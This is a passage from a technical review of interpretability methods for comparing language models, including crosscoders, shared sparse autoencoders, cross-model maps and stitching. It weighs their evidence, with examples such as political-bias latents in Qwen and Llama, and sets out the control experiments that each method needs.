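| Hong Kong | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong, Covid-19 origins, South China Sea | No | No | 1 of 3 each | 1 of 5 each |

The paper therefore gives the stability of American exceptionalism as two runs out of three when counting only the seeds at 5 percent, and as four out of five when counting all partition sizes.

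Some of these matches are quite loose. In the run with 3 percent reserved, the latent counted as American exceptionalism has a label about political rhetoric and strong claims about American politics and achievements. In one of the runs with 5 percent, the latent counted as Chinese Communist Party alignment is about authoritarian governments in general. Steering with the corresponding latents from every run would show whether they have the same effect.

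An ordinary crosscoder also found a latent for authoritarian governments with a focus on China. That latent ranked only 1,898th in one-sidedness, so someone checking the top thousand would have missed it. The ordinary crosscoder found no latent for American exceptionalism, but neither did one of the dedicated runs. Because the ordinary crosscoder was trained only once, it's hard to tell the effect of the design from chance.

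### Most exclusive latents mark no clear difference

The latents above are a small selection. In the main Llama and Qwen run, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had labels that described them well. These were too many to read, so the researchers had Claude flag those that might relate to harmful content or behaviour. Claude flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama.

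Most of these were about ordinary safety topics, and the two lists overlapped heavily. Both models had "exclusive" latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety training, and they refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

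Some latents with the maximum exclusivity score probably represent concepts that both models have. A random sample of these latents includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. It seems very likely that Qwen also represents hiking trails.

The researchers suspect that many of these are false positives, but suggest that the two models may also implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The design probably contributes too, because each model has thousands of reserved latents and training will use them for anything that reduces the error. If there aren't enough real differences to fill them, they will represent concepts that both models have, often with a separate latent for each model. Political latents didn't show this duplication, since none of Llama's exclusive latents promoted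 the Chinese government's position and none of Qwen's promoted American exceptionalism.

The crosscoder is therefore best used to produce a list of candidates, as Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend. Researchers still have to steer with each candidate and test the models' behaviour separately. Training the crosscoder doesn't require a list of suspected differences, but the flagging step filtered specifically for things like bias, censorship, deception and violence, so it would mostly have missed differences unrelated to harm.

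Even when a latent is correctly identified as exclusive to one model, the other model may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim that Qwen has a specific direction for supporting the Chinese Communist Party, which affects its behaviour and has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They don't conclude that Llama is unaware of what such support means.

The evidence for that narrower claim is incomplete, because a failed map doesn't prove there is no counterpart. A more direct test would be to derive a vector in Llama itself from the difference between answers that support the Chinese government's position and answers that don't. If that vector steered Llama in the same way, Llama would have a counterpart that the map missed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise a similar doubt about comparing models with crosscoders in general. Even if a latent correctly predicts a difference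 in behaviour, it may reflect a superficial difference in representation rather than a difference in how the models process information.

### What the angle between two decoder vectors means

A shared latent has one decoder vector in each model, but the cosine between these vectors does not necessarily measure how similar the feature is in the two models. Using it that way led to a puzzling result in a comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts.

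Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a small mixture-of-experts model and a small dense model from scratch. Both had five layers, used the same number of weights per token, and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. The researchers then trained an ordinary crosscoder on the third layer of both models. It classified many latents as shared, but the two decoder vectors for each of these latents, one for each model, had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common.

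The cosines don't support this conclusion, because the models were trained separately and have unrelated coordinates. Suppose a latent has the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models, so the cosine is 1. Rotating the second model's activation space by 90 degrees changes its decoder vector to (0, 1) and the cosine to 0, but doesn't affect what the model does or how well a crosscoder can reconstruct its activations. A rotation by 180 degrees would make the cosine −1. The cosine depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, and between two large models with unrelated axes it should be close to zero even for a feature they represent identically. If the models have different widths, as GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model do, the cosine isn't defined.

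The cosine is informative when both vectors belong to the same coordinate system. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, a low cosine may mean that the fine-tuned model uses the feature differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this interpretation on artificial data and found that the cosines fell when they rotated the shared features further apart. Comparing layers of a single model also makes sense, because all layers add to the same residual stream. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most features changed noticeably from layer to layer but stayed much more similar than expected by chance.

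To get more reliable shared latents, Chaudhari and colleagues gave a designated set of latents the same decoder vector in both models. They report cosines of about 1 for these latents, which follows from the definition. The remaining latents in the shared range still had low cosines, some close to −1.

Cosines near −1 are odd, because unrelated axes should give values near 0. They may be a side effect of forcing vectors to be equal. Suppose a concept has the vector *p* in one model and *q* in the other. A designated shared latent can add only the same vector to both, for example the average, (*p* + *q*)/2. A second latent can then correct the error exactly by adding (*p* − *q*)/2 in the first model and (*q* − *p*)/2 in the second. Its two vectors have equal length and opposite directions, so it would count as shared with a cosine of −1. Chaudhari and colleagues don't test this explanation.

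This would also fit the researchers' trouble with the sparsity penalty. For fine-tuned models, they could reduce the penalty on these latents to a tenth to a fifth of the usual one. Here that gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7 times the usual penalty. A low penalty encourages the crosscoder to rely on the latents it applies to, which would hurt reconstruction if their vectors can't be right for both models.

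Their final crosscoder explained about 87 percent of the variance. It had 18,940 latents classified as shared, 3,226 as dense-only and 910 as mixture-of-experts-only. They conclude from these counts that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer features of its own. But the cut-offs are generous, since a latent counts as dense-only even if its vector in the mixture-of-experts model is 60 percent as long as its vector in the dense model. The relative norms also didn't form the three separate groups usually seen with fine-tuned models, so different cut-offs could change the counts considerably.

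Chaudhari and colleagues also conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features. However, its exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's exclusive latents fired less often than the shared ones. Latents that fire often tend to be broad or to mix several things, so this seems to be evidence against the conclusion. Reading the text on which the latents fire would help to test it, but the researchers leave that to future work.

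One way to compare decoder vectors without common coordinates is to compute the cosines between latents within each model and check whether latents that point in similar directions in one model also do so in the other. Rotating either model leaves these cosines unchanged. Ognev and colleagues did this for the latents that all four of their models use, and found a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.00 when they shuffled the pairing. The geometry of the latents therefore partly agrees across model families, though the researchers consider this weaker evidence than the fact that the models select the same latents for the same text.

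## One dictionary shared by several models

An ordinary crosscoder needs activations from all its models to compute which latents fire. This is fine for a single comparison of two models, but it is a serious drawback for researchers who want to describe a dictionary once and then use it on whichever model they are studying. Later designs give each model an encoder that can work alone, while all the models share one numbered set of latents.

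### From one random encoder to a joint selection

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such a dictionary on three image models. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose one model at random and encode a batch of its activations, keeping only a fixed number of the most active latents.
2. Pass the result through every model's decoder, to reconstruct all three models' activations for the same images.
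3. Add up the errors, and update only the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

Each decoder learns only from its own encoder's output. The alignment comes from the encoders, because an encoder gets a lower loss if the other models' decoders can use its output too. But two encoders can still activate different latents for the same image.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) added that constraint. Each model's encoder gives every latent a score. SPARC adds up the scores across models and keeps the 64 latents with the highest totals in every model, though each model has its own activation strengths. A second term in the loss, called cross-reconstruction, trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

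To test whether a latent means the same thing in two image encoders and a text encoder, the researchers took the 50 examples on which it fired most strongly in each. They then compared the object labels of those examples, with a score of 1 if the labels were the same and equally frequent:

| Design | Overlap of labels |
|---|---|
| Separate selection | 0.17 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.22 |
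| Separate selection with cross-reconstruction | 0.26 |
| Joint selection | 0.73 |
| Joint selection with cross-reconstruction (SPARC) | 0.80 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the improvement. Some of that improvement is automatic, because SPARC lets a latent fire in one model only on examples where it has selected that latent for every model. Training takes more computation, since *M* models require *M*² reconstructions per step instead of *M*. It is still practical with stored activations, and training ten encoders took about two hours on one H100 processor.

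The bigger problem is that selecting latents again requires every model. SPARC never trains an encoder to select them well by itself. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on four language models, it explained an average of 73 percent of the variance with joint selection but 61 percent with separate selection for each model. For Gemma, the figure fell from 63 to 25 percent.

### How SharedSAE is trained

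SharedSAE combines the two approaches by using joint selection for half of the training and a single random model's selection for the other half. For each matched piece of text, model *m* has an activation *x*ₘ, and its encoder computes

*a*ₘ = ReLU(*E*ₘ(*x*ₘ − *b*ₘ) + *c*ₘ),

a list of 32,768 latent activations. Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. With probability one half, add up *a*ₘ/‖*a*ₘ‖ over all the models and select the 128 latents with the highest totals. Otherwise, choose one model at random and select the 128 highest entries in its own list.
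2. Set all other latents to zero in every model, and reconstruct each model's activation with its own decoder.
3. Rescale each model's encoder output to the length of every other model's output for the same text, and pass the selected latents through that other model's decoder.
4. Minimise the average relative error of both kinds of reconstruction, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

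Dividing by the length in step 1 prevents the model with the largest activations from determining the selection. Suppose we can select only one of three latents. Model A's list is (3, 4, 0), and model B's is (0, 300, 400). The plain sum is (3, 304, 400), which selects the third latent even though it is inactive in A. After dividing each list by its length, the sum is (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), which selects the second latent, the only one active in both models. The division affects only the selection and leaves each model's activation strengths unchanged.

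Removing single-model selection from the method lowered the reconstruction score for Gemma working alone from 0.73 to 0.16. Removing cross-reconstruction hardly changed each model's own reconstruction, but it lowered the share of variance that one model's latents explained in another from 0.60 to 0.04. Selecting the same latents is therefore not enough to make the activation strengths interchangeable between models.

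### What four language models share

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using 3.9 million matched positions from educational web pages. They compared it with dedicated autoencoders, one per model, that had the same dictionary size and number of active latents. The table gives averages over the four models, with latents selected separately for each model. "Loss recovered" is 1 if replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the next-token loss unchanged, and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average activation.

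| | Variance explained | Loss recovered | KL divergence from original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated autoencoders | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 1.534 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6 percent of the variance that dedicated autoencoders explain. Its effect on predictions varies more between models. The KL divergence is on average 20 percent higher than with dedicated autoencoders, and 66 percent higher for Qwen3. This increase is hard to see in the figures for recovered loss because they are measured against a very low baseline, in which everything is replaced with the average activation.

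The models also use the latents in similar ways. Ognev and colleagues correlated each latent's activations between pairs of models, again with each model selecting latents on its own, and found a median correlation of 0.785. When they instead matched each latent in one model's dedicated autoencoder with its best partner in another model's, the median was 0.428. Even two autoencoders trained separately on the same Qwen3 model reached only 0.77 with this kind of matching. SharedSAE's training rewards agreement and separate training doesn't, so the comparison is better evidence of the dictionary's usefulness than of the models' similarity. The shared dictionary's median was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, so the agreement isn't limited to the training text.

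On a typical token, all four models select 59 of the same 128 latents, compared with about three expected by chance. Those 59 explain 72.5 percent of the variance, almost as much as the 74.6 percent explained by each model's 59 strongest latents.

Only 24 of the 32,768 latents responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. As with the reserved latents of Jiralerspong and Bricken, this number mostly reflects the design, because SharedSAE, like a BatchTopK crosscoder, favours latents that help several models. It therefore doesn't show that the models have almost no features of their own.

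### Attaching a new model

To add a model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have trained and give the new model its own encoder and decoder. These learn to reconstruct its activations from the latents that the original models select for the same text. For half of the training, the new model selects the latents instead.

They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training a dictionary on the other three, and then attaching the model they had left out. Working alone, the attached models explained on average about 98 percent as much variance as a dedicated autoencoder. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its layers, reached 97 percent. Without the training steps in which it selected latents alone, it explained only 35 percent of the variance instead of 78 percent. An instruction-tuned Llama and a model from Tencent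 explained slightly more variance than their dedicated autoencoders. This must come from differences in training, because a dedicated autoencoder could in principle learn the same weights.

Attaching a model this way lets researchers reuse the existing descriptions of latents. Latent 8319, for example, fires on the word "free" in all four original models, so anyone who attaches a fifth model already has a description for it. The method doesn't save much training, because the new encoder and decoder have as many weights as a dedicated autoencoder. Each of the four tests took 45 to 49 minutes on one graphics processor.

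### The comparison with an affine map

Cross-reconstruction can also predict one model's activations from another's. Ognev and colleagues compared it with a ridge regression map fitted on 1.7 million positions. On average, the map explained 61.0 percent of the variance in the target model's activations, and the shared latents explained 72.6 percent. The latents did better on all twelve ordered pairs of models, by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points.

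However, cross-reconstruction receives information about the target model's activation that the ridge map doesn't. It rescales the source model's latents using the length of the target model's encoder output for the same token, whereas the ridge map has to predict the activation's size as well as its direction. In the joint selection used for the main cross-reconstruction results, the target model also helps choose the 128 latents, and this choice carries a lot of information about the activation to be predicted.

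A single learned constant per model can replace the length. In an earlier version of the experiment, this reduced the variance explained from 60.2 to 54.5 percent, with most of the loss in Gemma. If the final version lost the same 5.7 points, the latents would still beat the ridge map on average. But the two versions used different amounts of data and different numbers of active latents, and the loss could reverse the result for pairs that involve Gemma. This estimate also leaves out the effect of the joint selection.

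Another experiment removes both advantages. The source model alone selects the latents, a fixed constant rescales them, and the target model's decoder turns them into an activation that replaces the original. This recovered 92 to 96 percent of the loss, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the target's own latents, although the KL divergence roughly doubled. One model's latents can therefore replace another's quite well without any information from the target. But Ognev and colleagues report no such test for the ridge map, so it's unclear whether the latents are better than an affine map. Giving the ridge map the target's length, or withholding it from the latents in the final version, would make the comparison fair.

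If the shared dictionary beat a linear map fitted by ridge regression in a fair comparison, the advantage could come from its nonlinear selection of the highest latents or from its far larger number of parameters. A small neural network trained to predict the same activations might also beat ridge regression without containing any interpretable latents.

### Where meaning and function diverge

A shared description is only useful if it fits the latent in every model. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents from the text on which they fire most strongly. They then scored the descriptions in each model on four properties: whether the description is clear, whether the latent responds to what it describes, whether it responds to little else, and whether changing the latent changes the described behaviour. The last property is called faithfulness. Here is how strongly the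 scores correlate between models, with one description written from all the models' examples or with the clearest of four written from individual models:

| Score | Joint description | Clearest individual description |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Responsiveness | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Purity | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The first three correlations are high, and good descriptions carry over from one model to another. Joint descriptions with a clarity of at least 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. However, only 17 percent of the joint descriptions reached 0.9 in any model. Few automatic descriptions of the dedicated autoencoders reached 0.9 in their own model either (4 to 10 percent), so sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to be the cause of the low clarity.

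In a separate test, the researchers described each of 90 latents four times, once from each model's examples, without looking at the other models' descriptions. For 88 latents, all four descriptions were of the same concept. Most of the 90 came from a pool chosen for high correlations and wide use, so the rate would probably be lower for the dictionary as a whole.

The low correlations for faithfulness suggest that a latent can mean the same thing in two models but affect their output differently. Noise may explain part of the low correlations. Faithfulness scores were low in general, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the underlying effects are the same. Measuring faithfulness twice in one model and correlating the two sets of scores would show how high a correlation to expect between models.

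The contrast is less clear in a second set of scores. Scores for how latents relate to the input correlated at 0.52 between models, and scores for their effect on the output correlated at 0.48.

Ognev and colleagues also added latents' decoder vectors to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The typical overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This understates the similarity because translations don't count as matches. For example, a latent for rock layers raised words like "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

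They then steered with 12 latents, ten of them for broader concepts. At a strength typical of each latent's strongest natural activations, the described concept appeared in an additional 16 to 22 percent of texts, with little loss of coherence. Random latents at the same strength changed the rate by at most 4 percentage points. Latents for geology and for writing in capitals worked in all four models when the researchers doubled the strength. Latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never worked. A latent's description is therefore a reasonable guide to where it fires in a new model, but the effect of steering with it needs to be tested in that model.

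### One gated dictionary for all models

In SharedSAE, the models share the numbering of the latents, but each has its own decoder vectors. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) also shares decoder vectors. It uses fixed random projections to give all models' activations the same width, so that one encoder can serve every model. A learned gate between 0 and 1 then divides each latent's activation between a shared decoder and a private decoder for the current model.

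They tested the method only on image models. With three of them, the shared part explained 54 percent of the variance, and both parts together explained 60 percent. Training a separate autoencoder for each model explained 71 percent.

The shared latents probably don't behave the same way in all three models. If they did, the shared decoder would produce the same vector for each model. But the random projections give the models unrelated axes, so their activations for one image should be nearly perpendicular. A single vector can explain only about a third of the variance of three perpendicular vectors of similar length. The shared latents must therefore fire differently in different models to reach 54 percent, and some may serve mainly one model.

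Zhu and Luo also attached CLIP, a model not used in the original training, by training a linear adapter and a private decoder. The shared part explained about half of the variance, and the shared and private parts together explained 83 percent, more than for the original models. If they measured variance after the adapter, the total may be higher because the adapter made its own output easier to reconstruct.

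### Linear adapters to a common dense space

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) first build a shared space, then train tools on it. Each model has one linear adapter into the 3,072-dimensional space and another out of it. Two small neural networks, shared by all models, process activations on the way in and out, so the complete translation isn't linear. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and places activations for the same text close together.

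The shared space was trained on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and then frozen. Attaching OLMo-2-7B required training only its adapters, and 10,000 matched positions were enough to identify the right text from its activations 99.6 percent of the time. A pair of adapters has 13 to 25 million parameters, compared with about 134 million in a SharedSAE encoder and decoder for a model of width 2,048.

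Existing tools then work on any attached model, with some losses:

- **Probes.** Probes trained on the four original models scored 0.959 on OLMo, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.966 on the original models. Some of these tests are easy. The toxic examples are online comments and the others are news articles, for instance, so a probe can succeed by recognising the source.
- **Autoencoders.** One autoencoder in the common space served all five models, but it raised their next-token loss two to six times as much as native autoencoders did. Kim and colleagues report that it keeps 94 to 99 percent of the native autoencoders' usefulness, but they measure this against replacing the activation with zeros, which is a very low baseline.
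- **Descriptions in words.** A network that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations also gave useful descriptions of other models' translated activations. From these, a classifier identified which of nine categories a text belonged to 85 to 94 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for Qwen2.5-7B itself. Sentiment in OLMo was an exception, with only 6 percent correct.

A model's later layers can also process activations translated from another model. When Kim and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token with a translated one, the target model still made its original prediction 72 to 88 percent of the time. This test is much easier than stitching whole models together, because all earlier tokens keep the target's own activations, and later layers can retrieve information from them.

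The results apply only to models that passed a preliminary test. For each candidate, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge regression map from its activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B and checked whether the predicted activation identified the right text among 4,096. The predictions identified the right text about 99 percent of the time for four candidates and less than 5 percent of the time for five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The rejected models seem unlikely to be incompatible with the others, since SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma 3 model and Lee and Kondor transferred safety monitors to Mistral-7B. One possible cause of the low scores is outlier activations, which can dominate a least-squares fit.

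### Choosing between a dictionary and a map

A map between the two models is usually the better choice for transferring an existing steering vector or probe. It can be applied to any direction, whereas a dictionary can only approximate a direction that isn't among its latents. It also takes little compute to fit, since a map between two streams 2,048 wide has about 4 million parameters.

Connecting ten models directly in both directions takes 90 maps. Translating through one central model reduces this to 18, but most translations then accumulate the errors of two maps and lose whatever the central model doesn't represent. Adapters to a common space also need only one pair per model, and are worth considering if a probe or other tool has to work on many models.

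A shared dictionary makes more sense if researchers don't yet know which features to look for, or want to describe features once for a whole group of models. SharedSAE's main run took about four hours on one processor, not counting the work of collecting activations and writing descriptions. But its four models are small and its training text was all English, so the work required and the quality of the results are unknown for large or multilingual models.

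Ognev and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. Instead of training an encoder and decoder for a new model, they mapped its activations into Qwen3's space, used Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back:

| | Gemma-3-1B, map | Gemma-3-1B, own encoder and decoder | Qwen3.5-2B, map | Qwen3.5-2B, own encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with original models' latents | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
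| Variance explained, relative to a dedicated autoencoder | 69% | 98% | 67% | 97% |

A map is therefore nearly as good for identifying active latents, but much worse for reconstructing the activation. Someone who only wants to monitor a new model with existing descriptions could start with a map, then train an encoder and decoder if they need accurate reconstructions.

Both methods are weak on rare features. A map fitted on general text may distort their directions, and a dictionary of limited size may have no latent for them. If a rare concept matters and labelled examples are available, deriving a vector directly in the target model is safer than either method. For finding features that only one model has, a crosscoder with reserved latents is a better starting point than SharedSAE.

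## Controls that show whether the agreement comes from the models or from the method

Researchers fit maps and train shared dictionaries to make two models agree, so some agreement will appear even if the models have little in common. A map may have enough free parameters to fit noise, or it may exploit quirks of the target model instead of matching its activations. A shared dictionary may contain latents that fire together mainly because training rewarded that.

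### Maps that can fit noise

Sadeghi and Becker's maps from Llama use 4,096 source coordinates and 12,800 texts, so the regression for each target coordinate has about three examples per coefficient. Even if the two models had nothing in common, ordinary least squares would explain about 32 percent (4,096/12,800) of the variance in the texts used for fitting, because it would fit chance correlations. With 4,096 texts or fewer, it would explain all of the variance.

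On new texts, the same map would have an *R*² of about −0.47 if the activations were normally distributed, which is much worse than always guessing the average. Ridge regression would raise this to about zero by shrinking the coefficients almost to zero. A high *R*² on the fitting data is therefore weak evidence. A clearly positive *R*² on held-out text, which Sadeghi and Becker's maps achieve, can't come from fitting noise.

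Similarity scores that don't involve a fitted map have a related problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores such as CKA rise with the width of the models even when the representations are unrelated. If two unrelated models of width *d* varied equally in all directions, their CKA on *n* texts would be about *d*/(*n* + *d*). At a width of 4,096, that is 0.24 with 12,800 texts and 0.80 with 1,024. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline but doesn't remove it. Counting shared nearest neighbours is much less prone to this problem. With ten neighbours per text and 1,024 texts, two unrelated models share about 1 percent of their neighbours.

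Searching for the best pair of layers inflates the score further. A 32-layer model and a 42-layer model have 1,344 pairs of layers, and the highest of that many chance scores will be well above their average. Chen and colleagues search only the larger model's layers, which limits this effect.

The measured similarity also depends on which maps the researchers allow. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image classifiers. In every pair, an affine map explained more variance than a rotation with rescaling, which explained more than a plain rotation. This is expected, since every rotation is also an affine map. A fair baseline for an affine map is therefore another affine map fitted to data with no real relationship.

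They also recommend testing a map in both directions. If one model's activations contain all the information in the other's and more, a map from the first model to the second can work perfectly while the reverse map fails.

### Maps trained on the final task

In the early stitching experiments on image networks, researchers trained the map to make the stitched network classify images correctly. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used this method on 16 small image classifiers they had trained, stitching every block of each network into every block of every other. The stitched networks reached nearly 90 percent accuracy whenever the sending layer was at least as deep, relative to its network's length, as the receiving layer. The researchers had expected success only between layers at similar depths, but stitching worked even from near the end of one network into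 the beginning of another.

A map from a late layer to an early one may work because the late layer still contains all the details the early layer needs. Alternatively, the sender's late layer may already encode that the picture shows a cat, so the map only has to produce some input that makes the receiver output "cat", even if that input doesn't resemble anything the receiver gets from real pictures. Hernandez and colleagues call this second explanation the hacking hypothesis. They tested it by measuring how far the maps' outputs were from the receiver's normal activations, but the results were inconclusive.

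Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence that a stitched network can be accurate even when the mapped activations are unlike the receiver's own. They trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike the ones the layer normally produces. When they trained maps on the classification task, the stitched networks were accurate, but the detector could usually tell the mapped activations from real ones, often perfectly. They also tried direct matching, which trains the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations. When directly matched maps gave high accuracy, the detector did not flag their outputs as abnormal.

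They also checked whether each method could identify the right layer. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, it should be the layer in the same position. The table shows how often each method got this right:

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
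|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

With maps trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. No method did well at matching layers between two transformers, where random guessing among 12 layers would be right 8 percent of the time. Neighbouring transformer layers may be too alike to tell apart.

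This criticism mostly applies to the image results, because Chen et al. and Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps by matching activations, not by minimizing next-token loss. A milder version of the problem remains when researchers choose the steering strength that works best in the target model.

Direct matching can fail in the opposite way, by missing a direction that varies little but matters a lot. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't get high accuracy from directly matched maps, even with several times more training. When a directly matched map fails, that is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, while the failure of a task-trained map is stronger evidence, as Balogh and Jelasity point out, because such maps succeed so easily.

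Stitching can work even between networks that rely on different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, then trained one network to classify the images by colour and another to classify them by shape. Stitching the colour network into the shape network worked at every layer they tried and gave higher accuracy than the shape network alone.

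The colour network might have kept some information about shape by accident, so a second test used images that contained only a plain colour. The receiver was a network trained on greyscale digits, which was 99 percent accurate on its own task. The stitched network sorted the colours with 100 percent accuracy. Stitching worked even with random vectors scattered around ten random centres, because a linear map can send ten centres in a high-dimensional space to any ten points. The map only has to send one centre to a point that the receiver classifies as 0, another to a point that it classifies as 1, and so on.

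Accurate next-token prediction is much harder for the method alone to produce, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens in varied contexts. Testing a single steering vector is closer to the digit experiment, because the vector only has to produce one effect.

Direct matching doesn't completely solve this problem either. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one network on photographs with a coloured pixel that revealed the class, and another on ordinary photographs. When they fitted the map on photographs with the pixel, every method they tried, including direct matching, gave the two networks' deep layers high similarity scores.

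Their remedy uses images that the first network can't tell apart:

1. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activation is almost the same as for a real photograph of, say, a cat.
2. They record how the second network responds to the adjusted noise.
3. They fit the map to reproduce that response, then test it on normal images.

If the first network uses only the pixel, the adjusted noise doesn't have to look like a cat, so the second network won't respond as if it were a cat. With this method, the measured similarity between the two networks quickly fell to chance. It fell less for networks that used the same information and differed only in their starting weights. The tests covered only image classifiers, and the method would be harder to use with text because tokens can't be adjusted gradually.

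Language data can contain similar shortcuts. If every angry text in the fitting data were also in capitals, a map could send the source model's direction for capitals to the target model's direction for anger. Testing the mapped vector on calm text in capitals would reveal this.

### Latents trained to fire together

In a standard crosscoder, a latent's activations in the two models match by definition. SharedSAE's encoders can produce different activations, but they are trained to produce similar ones, so the correlations between models partly reflect the training objective.

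Agreement between two separate encoders on text that wasn't used for training still shows that both models' activations contain information about the same property of the text. But training selects for properties on which the encoders can agree, and the models may not use those properties for anything.

Two models' features could agree partly because both models process the same text. In an untrained transformer, the residual stream still contains the current token's embedding, plus the layers' random outputs. A dictionary shared between a trained and an untrained model would therefore probably learn latents that respond to particular words and fire together in both models. Training such a dictionary would show how much of the agreement between two trained models depends on what they have learned.

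### What each control rules out

| Control | What researchers do | What a clear difference from the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Pair each activation with one from a different text | Chance agreement due to width, flexible maps or a search over layers |
| Untrained network | Replace one model with a randomly initialised copy | A map that does the work by itself, or agreement due only to the input |
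| Held-out concepts | Remove the concept from the fitting data | A map that learned this concept's direction from examples |
| Random directions at equal side effect | Steer with random directions that disturb neutral text equally | An effect that any strong push would have |
| Mismatched latents | Compare a latent with a different latent in the other model | Similarities that all latents share |

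**Shuffled pairs.** Gröger and colleagues keep one model's activations in place, shuffle the other's many times, and compute the similarity score after each shuffle. They choose a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, for example only 5 percent of the time. They set any score below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that perfect similarity remains 1. If the threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. Researchers who search for the best pair of layers have to repeat the search after every shuffle.

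This is a weak test, because passing it shows only that the two models respond to the same text in related ways. An untrained network would probably pass too.

**Untrained networks.** *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the map itself has learned. When Hernandez and colleagues did this, accuracy was low except at some combinations of layers near the ends of the networks, so their maps generally couldn't solve the task without a trained sender. The success of random vectors in the digit experiment is consistent with this, since those vectors already came in ten groups, one for each class. The control rules out a map that solves the task alone, but not one that exploits a sender with different information.

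**Held-out concepts.** Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on neutral text, and Murphy and Brostow leave out every word that shares a stem with a test word. But a map fitted on the directions for "wolf" and "cat" may still put "dog" in roughly the right place by interpolating between related concepts. Leaving out all animals would be a stricter test.

A random direction of the same length as the carried steering vector is a weak control, because it may have little effect on later layers. It's fairer to increase its strength until it shifts predictions on neutral text as much as the carried vector does. Carried vectors for unrelated concepts are probably better still, because they have gone through the same map and point along directions that the target model uses.

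**Mismatched latents.** Ognev and colleagues compared the words promoted by matched latents with those promoted by mismatched ones, which rules out the possibility that all latents promote the same common words. For correlations between activations, the mismatched latents should also fire about as often as the matched ones, since two latents that fire on most text will overlap by chance.

A carried vector can outperform the native vector, although researchers often treat the native vector's performance as the upper limit. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, Chen and colleagues' carried vector for French worked far better than the native one. Deriving the native vector twice, from separate sets of examples, would show how much two good vectors can differ through noise alone.

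### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same model don't learn the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and found substantially different features. So if a latent from one model has no match in another model's dictionary, the cause may be how the autoencoders were trained rather than a difference between the models.

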